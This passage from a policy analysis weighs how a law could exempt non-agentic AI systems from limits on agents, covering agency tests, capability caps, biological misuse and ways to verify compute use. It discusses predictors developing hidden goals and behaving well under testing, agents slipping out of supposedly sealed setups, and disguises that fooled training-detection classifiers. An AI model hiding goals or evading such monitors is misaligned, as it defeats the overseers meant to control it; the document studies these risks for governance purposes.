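A limit on the number of actions is easier to enforce than a judgement about goals, but it depends on how an action is defined. Osogami would let developers propose the definition, and suggests counting only actions with effects outside the system, such as operating equipment or contacting people, not internal reasoning steps. A developer could then present a program of a thousand commands as a single action. Several agents could also share the work. With a limit of 50 actions each, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board could have taken 60,000 actions between them. Osogami would count the linked actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

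For scientific work, counting choices makes more sense than counting actions. A robot that tests 31 doses from a list approved by a scientist takes 31 actions, but it doesn't change its plan when it sees the results. A robot that tests ten doses, picking each one based on the previous result, makes ten choices without the scientist. A workable exemption could cover a deployed system only if a person approves each action, or each fixed list of actions, after seeing the latest results. The person would also have to understand the list, so a thousand-command program that the person can't follow wouldn't qualify.

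### Eight systems under the tests

The next table applies the four tests to eight systems. "No" means the test classes the system as non-agentic, and the last column applies the rule about choices.

| System | Training | What it can do | Measured behaviour | Use | Exempt if a person must make each choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot without tools | Agent, if trained on human approval | No | Partly goal-directed | No | Yes |
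| Scientist AI | No | No | Untested at full scale | Depends on what people connect to it | Yes, when it only answers questions |
| MAI-DxO | Agent, if its language models are | Agent, if it can order tests itself | Agent, within one case | Depends on the doctor's role | Yes, if the doctor orders each test |
| Automated laboratory choosing its next experiment | No, if it only calculates information gain | Agent | Agent, in a narrow field | Agent | No |
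| Proof-search system | Agent, if rewarded for finished proofs | No, if it can only call a proof checker | Agent | Agent | Depends on whether a call to the checker is an action |
| Team of coding agents | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | No |
| Self-driving car | Varies with the design | Agent | Agent | Agent | No |

The four tests clearly agree only on the protein predictor and the coding agents. The chatbot and the automated laboratory get almost opposite results. The chatbot may have acquired goals in training but can only write to its user, while the laboratory's software runs equipment all night but may have no goals in Bengio's sense.

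How the drafter combines the tests therefore matters as much as which ones she chooses. If a system has to pass all four, the exemption covers the protein predictor and perhaps, one day, Scientist AI. If passing any one is enough, it could cover everything in the table except the coding agents and some self-driving cars. The rule about choices gives more useful results because it depends on what the whole system does. Its main weakness is that it exempts the chatbot, which could still mislead or manipulate the person making the choices. A drafter who worries about that could add the training test for the most capable general models, but this would exclude nearly all of today's from the exemption.

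The self-driving car and the automated laboratory should probably stay legal too, but for a different reason: they are narrow. It would be better to give them their own clause than to stretch "non-agentic" to cover them.

### Drawing a line on a continuum

Some critics think no definition of this kind can work, because whether a system is an agent depends on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer. An observer can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places, and can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases,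 the observer needs a further principle about which goals are meaningful, and the system itself doesn't provide one.

*Mind The Gap* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that treating an agent's autonomy as a "level" or a slider is a technical mistake. That is hard to reconcile with systems like those in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, where the same model and tools need more or less user involvement depending on the design.

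Abel and colleagues are probably right about the science, but their argument is less of a problem for a statute than it might seem, because a legislature can choose the frame. It can define the system's boundary to include everything the operator has connected to the model, and specify which actions and choices count. The conversion of Scientist AI into an agent illustrates their point, since the model counts as a non-agent alone but as an agent with its script. A legislature can decide to apply the test to the model with its script.

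Law also often draws lines on continuous scales. England's legal limit for drivers of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood is useful even though nobody becomes dangerous at exactly that level. Osogami notes that the EU's AI Act similarly presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. He doubts that this is a good measure of the danger from agents, but developers can at least work out whether their model exceeds the threshold.

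A legal definition of an agent should avoid relying on an AI system's goals. A blood alcohol test gives roughly the same number whoever carries it out, but no comparable test exists for goals. A system's permissions, the choices it makes unsupervised and the rewards used to train it are all easier to establish, so a definition based on them is more likely to survive a court challenge.

These lines still leave hard cases, including the proof-search system. If a call to a proof checker counts as internal reasoning, the system can make a million attempts overnight and remain exempt, which would allow much of the mathematics that a limit on agents would otherwise stop. But a company could use the same argument to exempt an agent that designs and trains new AI models inside a sealed computer, and the agents in OpenAI's tests were also supposed to be sealed in. A safer clause would name the few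 programs an exempt system may call without permission, such as a particular proof checker, and treat every other call as an action.

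## Deciding whether permitted systems need a capability limit

Requiring a person to make each choice does not limit how capable an exempt system can be. A model that predicts the behavior of viruses better than any living virologist would qualify for the exemption, as would one that forecasts rain. The drafter therefore has to decide separately whether to limit the capability of exempt systems.

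### Five options and their costs to science

The drafter could set no cap, or set the same limit on training compute for every exempt system. She could cap only systems for dangerous domains such as virology, or only systems that score too high on tests of dangerous abilities. Or she could let developers build what they like but strictly control who uses it.

| Option | What it costs science | What it fails to prevent |
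|---|---|---|
| No cap | Nothing directly | Misuse, conversion into an agent, goals that nobody notices |
| One compute cap for everything | The largest general predictors and some large specialised models | Misuse of dangerous models that need little compute |
| Caps in dangerous domains | Some work on vaccines, antivirals and toxicology | Misuse of general models that learn the same subject |
| Caps triggered by capability tests | Delay, testing costs, and harmless models that fail by mistake | Harm from abilities the tests miss |
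| Free development with controlled access | Private use, modification and outside inspection of models | Theft, and misuse by the developer or its government |

How much a compute cap would hold back permitted systems depends on its level. A cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would exclude the largest ESM3 model, but it would hold back Scientist AI most, because Bengio and colleagues expect that fully optimising its training objective may take a very large amount of compute.

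In the worked example of a ten-year pause, an exemption that kept 60 per cent of AI's medical benefits saved 30 million lives. If a low cap on capability halved that share, 15 million of those people would die. Judged by lives alone, the cap would be justified only if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.19 percentage points.

### Misuse of scientific models

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the best-known demonstration that someone could turn a scientific model to harm. Their model designed drug molecules and penalised predicted toxicity, and the researchers reversed the scoring to reward it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, reports that the model then generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons and new structures with higher predicted toxicity.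 *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* adds that the data were public and that the results included the nerve agent VX. The study showed that such a model was easy to redirect, but the team made none of the molecules, so it left open whether the new poisons would work.

*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) described the study as a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) countered that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. That is a fair point about chemistry, since someone who can look up VX gains little from a longer list of poisons. It is weaker for biology, where a new agent might spread by itself or get past existing vaccines.

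Urbina's model would have counted as non-agentic, since it proposed molecules and took no further action. It also needed little compute to run. His company would have needed about 46,000 H100 chips to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in six hours, so a general compute cap would almost certainly not have covered the model.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used Evo and Evo 2, biological design models that learn from DNA sequences, to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of these viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has yet produced a working new human pathogen from an AI design.

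Developers' safeguards are fragile, however. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training it further on 110 such viruses. The altered model was modestly good at identifying coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

Many such tools are already public. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier assessment of 57 leading tools, which rated 13 red, for high concern, and 15 amber. Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 red tools (61.5 per cent) were fully open-source, and no cap on new models will recall them.

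The best evidence on whether AI helps a beginner in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others also had the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

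Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

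These participants used AI much as an exemption would allow, asking it about 23 questions a day and doing the work by hand. The result therefore offers some reassurance about non-agentic systems, but only for novices using models that are now well behind the best. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone on biological tasks done entirely on a computer. They also expect people with some university training, who can ask better questions and judge the answers, to gain more than novices. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge is probably a greater worry than anyone in the trial.

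### Conversion into a stronger agent

An agent built from a predictor gets its knowledge from that predictor, so a better predictor makes a more capable agent. If the law caps the capability of agents but not of predictors, anyone with access to the best predictor can use a short script to turn it into an agent far above the cap.

Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan only a short way ahead, or building question-answering systems that avoid questions about what to do. Neither suggestion fully solves the problem. A script can get around the second one by prompting the system to predict what a skilled negotiator would do next, which is a question about a person's behaviour. The pharmacologist also needs to ask which test to run, so a system that refused all questions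 about actions would be much less useful to her.

Aguirre's proposed risk tiers are also stricter for Scientist AI than his support for Tool AI suggests. A system that is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence needs registration, independent audits and an approved safety case. But he counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can *easily make it* carry out tasks with many steps. Scientist AI could meet that definition, which would put it in the AGI tier, where developers need approval for their safety and security plan before training starts.

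Evaluators could set the cap by turning the predictor into an agent themselves. They would connect it to the best available scaffolding in a sealed environment and check whether the result reaches the capability level at which the law forbids agents. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators in biology test a model together with its tools, because scaffolding can make a system more capable than the bare model. But the test would build what the law prohibits, so evaluators would have to begin with small versions of the predictor and stop well short of the limit.

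### Goals that emerge unnoticed

A very capable predictor might also come to pursue goals without anyone converting it into an agent, and use its answers to influence people. Bengio and colleagues take this possibility seriously and discuss self-fulfilling predictions as one way this could happen.

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system for the probability of an antibiotic shortage and publishes the answer. If the answer is 10 per cent, nobody hoards, and the chance of a shortage is 10 per cent. If the answer is 90 per cent, pharmacies stock up, and the chance is 90 per cent. Either answer would be accurate once people had read it, so something other than accuracy has to determine which one the system gives, and therefore how likely patients are to go without antibiotics.

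Bengio and colleagues would have the ministry ask for the probability *on the assumption that nobody sees the answer*. Only 10 per cent is then correct. This fails if the assumption contradicts what the system has learned, because a conditional probability is a ratio,

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X,Y)}{P(X)}$$

and when $P(X)$ is zero the ratio is 0/0, so any answer satisfies the training objective. They propose to reject such questions, with the guardrail as a second check.

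One of the theories the system uses to explain its data could also contain a goal. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely for two reasons. Instructions for pursuing a goal make a theory longer, and even ten extra bits cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions.

The argument about length holds for the theories, but a goal might instead arise in the neural network that approximates them, where length isn't counted in the same way. The argument about computing power weakens as the developer adds more, because a network with spare capacity loses less accuracy if it also plans. Bengio and colleagues support these points with reasoning rather than experiments, and say that emergent agency needs further research.

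Testing may not settle the question either, because a predictor with a hidden goal would, just as an agent would, have reason to behave well during tests. A cap limits the damage if the evaluators are wrong.

### Whether more compute makes a predictor safer

The main technical argument against a cap is that more compute should bring Scientist AI's answers closer to the correct probabilities, so a cap could make it more dangerous. An ordinary language model eventually runs short of human text to learn from, but Scientist AI can keep training on examples from its own world model. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect computing power to be the only limit on how well the network learns to draw conclusions from that model. They say current models, by contrast, become more prone to deception as training compute grows.

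If they are right, a cap would be especially harmful where people use the predictor for safety. Suppose a laboratory blocks any experiment with more than a 1 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen. Even an honest predictor can't be used to apply that rule if its estimates are typically off by three percentage points.

Bengio and colleagues can guarantee correct probabilities only as compute grows without bound, though, which doesn't establish that a system trained on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is safer than one trained on 10<sup>25</sup>. They compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can measure the height of any spot she visits but can never be sure she has found every peak. A predictor that has missed the right theory may be confidently wrong. They propose to reduce this risk by starting the system with all existing scientific theories,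 which helps when scientists have already thought of the right one.

Smaller errors, where the system has roughly the right theory but gets some details wrong, are easier to handle because researchers can estimate their size and set a stricter safety threshold to allow for them.

The claim that Scientist AI becomes both more accurate and safer with more compute can at least be tested at low cost. A developer could train versions with 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, then check whether the larger ones give better probabilities on unfamiliar questions and whether they show any sign of steering their users. If accuracy and safety improve together, the regulator would have grounds to raise the cap tenfold and repeat the test. If they don't, the regulator would have found this out while the system was still fairly weak. Even if the test succeeded, people could still misuse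 the system.

### How compute caps age

A fixed compute cap gets looser every year, because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If a model needs $C$ operations today and the cap is $L$, the time until an equally capable model fits under the cap is

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/L)}{\ln 3}\ \text{years}$$

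By this calculation, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> after about 2.1 years. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> would fit after 4.2 years, and one that needs 10<sup>27</sup> after 6.3 years.

Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. After another jump of that size, the 10<sup>25</sup> model would be less than four months from fitting under the cap.

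This helps scientists, because a fixed cap only delays a given ability, but a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to have the same effect. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change needs the executive council's approval to last more than thirty days. But after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, a cap that began at 10<sup>24</sup> would have to be at 10<sup>22</sup>, which 16 H100 chips can reach in about a week, so the regulator would be policing a great many ordinary university laboratories.

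To keep the compute cap effective for longer, MIRI would restrict research into better training methods. Any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. This list could hinder Scientist AI more than the cap, because Scientist AI's design depends on methods that nobody has yet used at the scale of the leading models.

The threefold rate comes from language models, and models of proteins or weather may improve faster or slower. Bengio and colleagues also plan to let Scientist AI spend extra time on a hard question, generating explanations that make its estimate more accurate, so its answers could improve without more training compute.

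### Limits by domain, by test and by access

A compute cap becomes outdated and misses small dangerous models, so a drafter worried about misuse should first consider what subject a system covers. Aguirre thinks that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher risk tier "even if narrow and passive". That seems right, since Urbina's model was narrow and had no goals but could still do harm.

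A capability limit for biology can leave most biological AI tools unrestricted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that help people design, engineer or optimise biological systems, and largely sets aside those for harmless classification, interpretation or quality control. RAND describes an assessment of 57 tools, 44 of which were not rated red. Chan and colleagues say the danger also depends on the setting, and class protein design as a moderate risk by itself but a higher one when the user can also order DNA or connect the model to an automated laboratory. They warn against suppressing capability indiscriminately, because the same models speed up work on vaccines and diagnostics that would protect people in an outbreak.

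A cap on virology tools would do little to limit a general predictor that had learned virology from published papers, so the drafter also needs capability tests. MIRI would prefer to base limits on capability too, but thinks nobody can reliably predict it before training. This objection is stronger for agents than for predictors, because an untested agent may already be dangerous on the developer's computers, while a predictor without hidden goals does nothing until someone uses its answers. Testing after training and before release is therefore more defensible for exempt systems than for agents.

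The tests are still poor. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that using a tool to design a new virus and then measuring its virulence would probably be too dangerous and too expensive. It recommends that governments start with regular reviews of published evidence. Written and computer-based tests are safer, but Chan and colleagues note that models can pass some of them through shortcuts, such as the length of a DNA sequence or the proportions of its four letters. A regulator that relied on those scores might restrict a harmless model.

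Controlling access hinders science less than a low capability cap, as long as researchers can get access quickly. Chan and colleagues consider it the most important safeguard for biological models, because a developer can't monitor a model's use or withdraw it after publishing the weights. Biological models also can't refuse harmful requests as chatbots can, since most of them work on sequences and have no representation of the user's intent. Regulators could also control the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data by hazard and keeping the riskier kinds in secure research environments, where approved users work on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection. Training a large model there may require a specially built computing cluster, which few universities could afford.

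Narrow models could make up for some of the lost access. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a powerful Scientist AI to train smaller models that each cover only one field. A hospital could then run a cardiology model on its own computers while the Scientist AI stayed with its developer. However, drafters would have to be careful about how they count training compute. Aguirre adds the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total. This stops developers from avoiding the cap by releasing only a small model trained from a huge one, but it would also ban the cardiology model if the Scientist AI had exceeded the cap.

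For a general predictor, the best arrangement is probably to require tests above a compute threshold, keep the weights closed, and give only vetted users access to detailed virology. These measures protect against misuse by outsiders, but do much less to stop the developer, which holds the full model and can switch off every control, or a government that orders the developer to do so. Either could build an agent from the predictor in an afternoon. Protecting against them requires a cap on how capable a system anyone may build. This is the strongest reason to keep a cap, even if it starts high and is raised as the evidence warrants.

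## Checking that exempt projects stay within the exemption

Another practical advantage of a compute cap is that an inspector can check it mostly by counting chips. A laboratory with 100 H100 chips can perform at most about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. If the cap is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, an inspector who has counted the chips and made sure that nobody can add more does not need to return for three years.

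An inspector can't verify an exemption based on a system's design from the chips alone, because the same 100 chips can train a predictor or an agent. Testing the model isn't enough either, since a predictor that passes every test becomes part of an agent if someone later connects it to a script. The inspector therefore has to find out where the chips are, whether they are training or running a model, what kind of training it is, which tools and networks the finished system can reach, and what its logs contain. The evidence gets weaker towards the end of that list, but the later items matter most for this kind of exemption.

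### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed inspection scheme of the nine proposals compared earlier. Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into facilities they have declared to the coalition's technical body. They would update a register of the chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) estimated that only about three factories in the world make the main processors for these chips.

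The threshold would bring a lot of ordinary science under inspection. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a laboratory might have to move its chips to a larger data centre, but it could keep using them remotely, as many researchers already do with rented chips.

Large sites are hard to hide, partly because one H100 draws about as much power as an average home. MIRI thinks that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and expects that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Missing the smallest sites is tolerable for a limit on training, since 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> operations at which MIRI's ban begins. It is more worrying for an exemption based on a system's design, because running a finished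 model takes far fewer chips than training it.

### Telling training from other work

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can learn something about what the chips are doing without reading anyone's data. Nvidia's chips already report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise training from nine of these readings, taken once a second. Across nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work as training. Training stands out partly because learning from a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only processing it.

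Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the hardest tests, which used new disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguised training. It caught at least 99.6 per cent when the training was spread over several chips, which is the more important case because large models need many chips. But the results hold only if the readings are genuine. Ensuring this in a data centre whose owner the inspector doesn't trust would require tamper-resistant hardware, which Rahman and Tajdari present as the next problem to solve.

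An inspector can bring her own instrument instead of relying on the owner's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would need physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

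A monitor can also learn only what the permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if the rate held, a site with 1,000 chips would have about 2,700 false alarms a day.

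Kimpson's monitor also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work to learn from. When the recording left out periods in which the chip was idle, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. An inspector can test whether the monitor still detects training by running some and checking that the alarm goes off. The monitor would suit a hospital that runs one diagnostic model all year much better than a research laboratory that starts a new kind of work every week.

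A single meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. When chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. It caught at least 96 per cent of openly run training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute recordings, but all the recordings were simulated. A compliant site can also set off the alarm by running a model over a large batch of questions, or by running a non-AI program with a similar cycle, so the rhythm doesn't prove that training is taking place.

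Power meters are much worse at showing how much computing a site has done. The energy used per operation depends on things an outside meter can't measure, such as the number format and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, for Nvidia's A100 chips, a power reading in the worst case can't rule out undeclared work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared format. If inspectors can rerun the declared work under known conditions, and several other restrictions apply, the figure falls to 5.9 per cent. If that figure also held for H100s, 5.9 per cent of a year's capacity at a site with 10,000 of them would be about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is still 19 times the threshold for MIRI's ban.

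Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical instead of watching for them. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slow connections between groups of chips would obstruct training models but still allow running them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, calls this approach promising and says it could probably use existing technology, but warns of numerous drawbacks, including that developers are learning to train models over slower connections.

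All these methods help with a site that is allowed to run models but not train them. A laboratory permitted to train Scientist AI would regularly set off a training detector without breaking any rules. None of these studies tried to distinguish training a predictor from training an agent, and it may not be possible from power draw alone. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts and learning from them, which might produce a recognisable pattern. But Bengio and colleagues plan to train Scientist AI partly on examples generated by its own world model, so its pattern could look similar.

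*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even the simpler distinction, between training and inference, may stop being a reliable boundary for regulators as developers get more out of the computing a model does while it runs.

### Checking what kind of training it is

An inspector has to examine the code and the data to find out what a developer is training. MIRI's draft would require this for every run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The developer would submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to check that the run used only methods on the approved list, then approve it in writing. The technical body could then ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if they showed worrying abilities.

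An approved list could work well for an exemption based on a model's design, because a legislature could use it to exclude training that rewards a model for its effects in the world. The inspector would look for any point where the results of using the model feed back into its training. But some of that feedback may leave no trace in the code. If a developer kept whichever version did best in use, for example, the only evidence might be an email or somebody's memory.

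Reading the code doesn't show that the developer ran it. The most practical check so far is to rerun small parts of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides a run into short segments and records the model's state at the start and end of each one, along with the data used in between. After the developer has committed to these records, a random draw selects the segments for the verifier to rerun, so the developer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. A segment passes if the rerun ends close enough to the recorded result.

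If a fraction $f$ of the segments don't match the declared training, $k$ random checks find at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If 5 per cent of the segments are wrong, checking 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a mismatch. If 1 per cent are wrong, the same chance requires about 300 checks. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so checking 60 segments in a run of 100,000 would repeat less than a thousandth of the computation.

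In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine occasional reruns with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour. Their method can also check whether particular data was used in training. That would help a regulator who has exempted a biological model on condition that it is never trained on data about viruses that infect people. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the largest of which is one-fiftieth the size of the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples.

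As *OVIG* (2026) points out, testing the finished model's behaviour doesn't establish that the developer followed the declared training process. Cryptographic proofs could, but they still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

Reruns also check only the training that a developer has declared. The inspector still has to account for the rest of the chips' time, which is difficult because power measurements have wide margins of error. She needs the records of declared work, the chip count and the meter readings together, because each provides some of the information that the others lack.

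### Tools, connections and logs

MIRI thinks it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and its draft relies mainly on preventing dangerous models from existing. Research on monitoring models in use is also at an earlier stage. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates the readiness of such methods, classes monitoring energy use per request as speculative and found no company that offers it as a product.

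An inspector can check a system's tools by reading its settings and then testing the tools. Relying on the settings alone would be unwise after the configuration error in the tests of Anthropic's models, so she should try to open an outside connection herself. If a person has to approve each laboratory test, she can ask the system to recommend one, leave it unapproved and see whether the robot moves. These checks are easy to run, but they show only how the system is set up on that day.

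Monitoring the data that enters and leaves a cluster gives more continuous evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all of this data without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could then compare a developer's logs with an independent record. The method doesn't cover undeclared computers.

Logs matter most for checking the rule that a person must make each choice. A useful log would show when the system recommended an action, who approved it, which results that person had seen and when the equipment acted. If every approval in an afternoon comes two seconds after the recommendation, the person approving them is probably not reading them.

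Checking is also harder when the model and the equipment are in different places. Suppose the pharmacologist's laboratory sends questions to a predictor in a distant data centre, and her assistant's script passes the answers to a robot. The data centre's logs contain only the questions and answers. If a question arrives every 40 seconds through the night, each including the result of the last test, a script is probably choosing the next test. But a script that works through a fixed list of 5,000 molecules also sends questions all night, and the exemption allows that if a person has approved the list. The logs can justify a visit to the laboratory, but only the visit can establish whether the work is within the exemption.

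### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

The laboratory's staff would know about the script long before an inspector did. MIRI's draft therefore relies on people as well as instruments. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, including those whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website also includes monitoring the researchers' whereabouts, which seems excessive for people doing permitted work.

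Exempt projects are likely to be among those that are hard to distinguish from restricted ones. MIRI's draft doesn't restrict research on specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, as long as the research doesn't advance general abilities, so someone has to check that it doesn't. A team that builds a general predictor needs much the same skills and chips as a team that builds an agent, so an auditor who attends its meetings may learn more than one who studies its electricity use.

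MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing them all regularly would take much more work. For people outside the leading companies, the draft depends more on whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation, cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a disclosure, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

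Nobody has yet tested these measures under an AI agreement. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, treats personnel as only part of a six-layer system that also includes mechanisms on the chips and instruments outside them. Combining these layers makes sense for an exemption by design, because a whistleblower can reveal a script that a power meter would miss, and the meter still works if nobody at the site speaks up.

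### Regulators at home and rivals abroad

A domestic regulator can have legal powers to demand code, enter buildings and question staff under oath. Governments already inspect some businesses continuously. MIRI notes that American meat plants can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Many exempt projects will also rent chips from a cloud company. Because the company, rather than the project, controls the hardware, Rahman and Tajdari's method could work there without new chips.

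None of this applies when the inspector comes from a rival state. The operator may have its own government's help, and the inspector can't trust readings from the operator's machines. MIRI cites an estimate that chips secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop. Until then, its draft relies on on-site inspectors, and the operator would have to switch the chips off if the technical body couldn't be sure enough about how they were being used.

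Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for an exemption based on a system's design than for a cap. A government may let foreign inspectors count its chips but refuse to let them read the code of its best biological prediction model. To reduce the problem, MIRI's draft would keep the data on site, forbid inspectors to remove storage devices and give them less physical access to sensitive facilities. But the reduced access would also make inspectors less sure of what a facility is doing, particularly what kind of training it is running.

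| What the inspector checks | Domestic regulator | Inspector from a rival state | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Registration, sales records and searches | Declared facilities, factory monitoring and intelligence | Feasible for large sites, uncertain at about 1,000 chips |
| Training or inference | Readings supplied by cloud companies | The inspector's own probes and meters | Demonstrated on single chips and small groups; only simulated for whole buildings |
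| Kind of training | Full access to code, data and staff | Supervised access and sample reruns | Reruns demonstrated on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Tools and connections | Live tests at the data centre and at the user's premises | Records of data entering and leaving the data centre | Mostly proposed |
| Logs and human approval | Logs, plus the power to question whoever gave the approval | Whatever logs the host state agrees to show | Mostly proposed |

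If a state suspects a violation in another country, MIRI's draft would let it request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours and would receive at most 20 visits a year. However, the executive council would have to approve each visit by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, though, and both countries would continue to gather intelligence.

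An international agreement will therefore probably have to rely mainly on the size of clusters and training runs. A national law can use finer distinctions, because its inspectors can read the code and visit the laboratory. A country could exempt AI systems with a non-agentic design from its own limits and also accept an international compute cap, but the exempt projects would then have to stay below that cap.

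### False alarms and follow-up inspections

Even a good monitoring system will mostly flag innocent sites if breaches are rare. Suppose that a country has 1,000 exempt sites and that 1 per cent of them, or ten, are in breach. The system detects 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites. It will flag nine of the ten sites in breach and about 50 of the 990 compliant ones. The probability that a flagged site is in breach is

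$$\frac{0.90\times 0.01}{0.90\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.15$$

About 85 per cent of the flagged sites have done nothing wrong. Better instruments improve this only modestly. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. If a system detected breaches with the same accuracy, about a quarter of the sites it flagged would be in breach. If one site in 1,000 were in breach, fewer than 2 per cent of the sites flagged by the original system would be in breach.

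Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the regulator runs the original system every month and the errors are independent, 46 per cent of compliant sites will get at least one false alarm in a year. A regulator that suspended exemptions at the first alarm would interrupt work at nearly half of the compliant sites.

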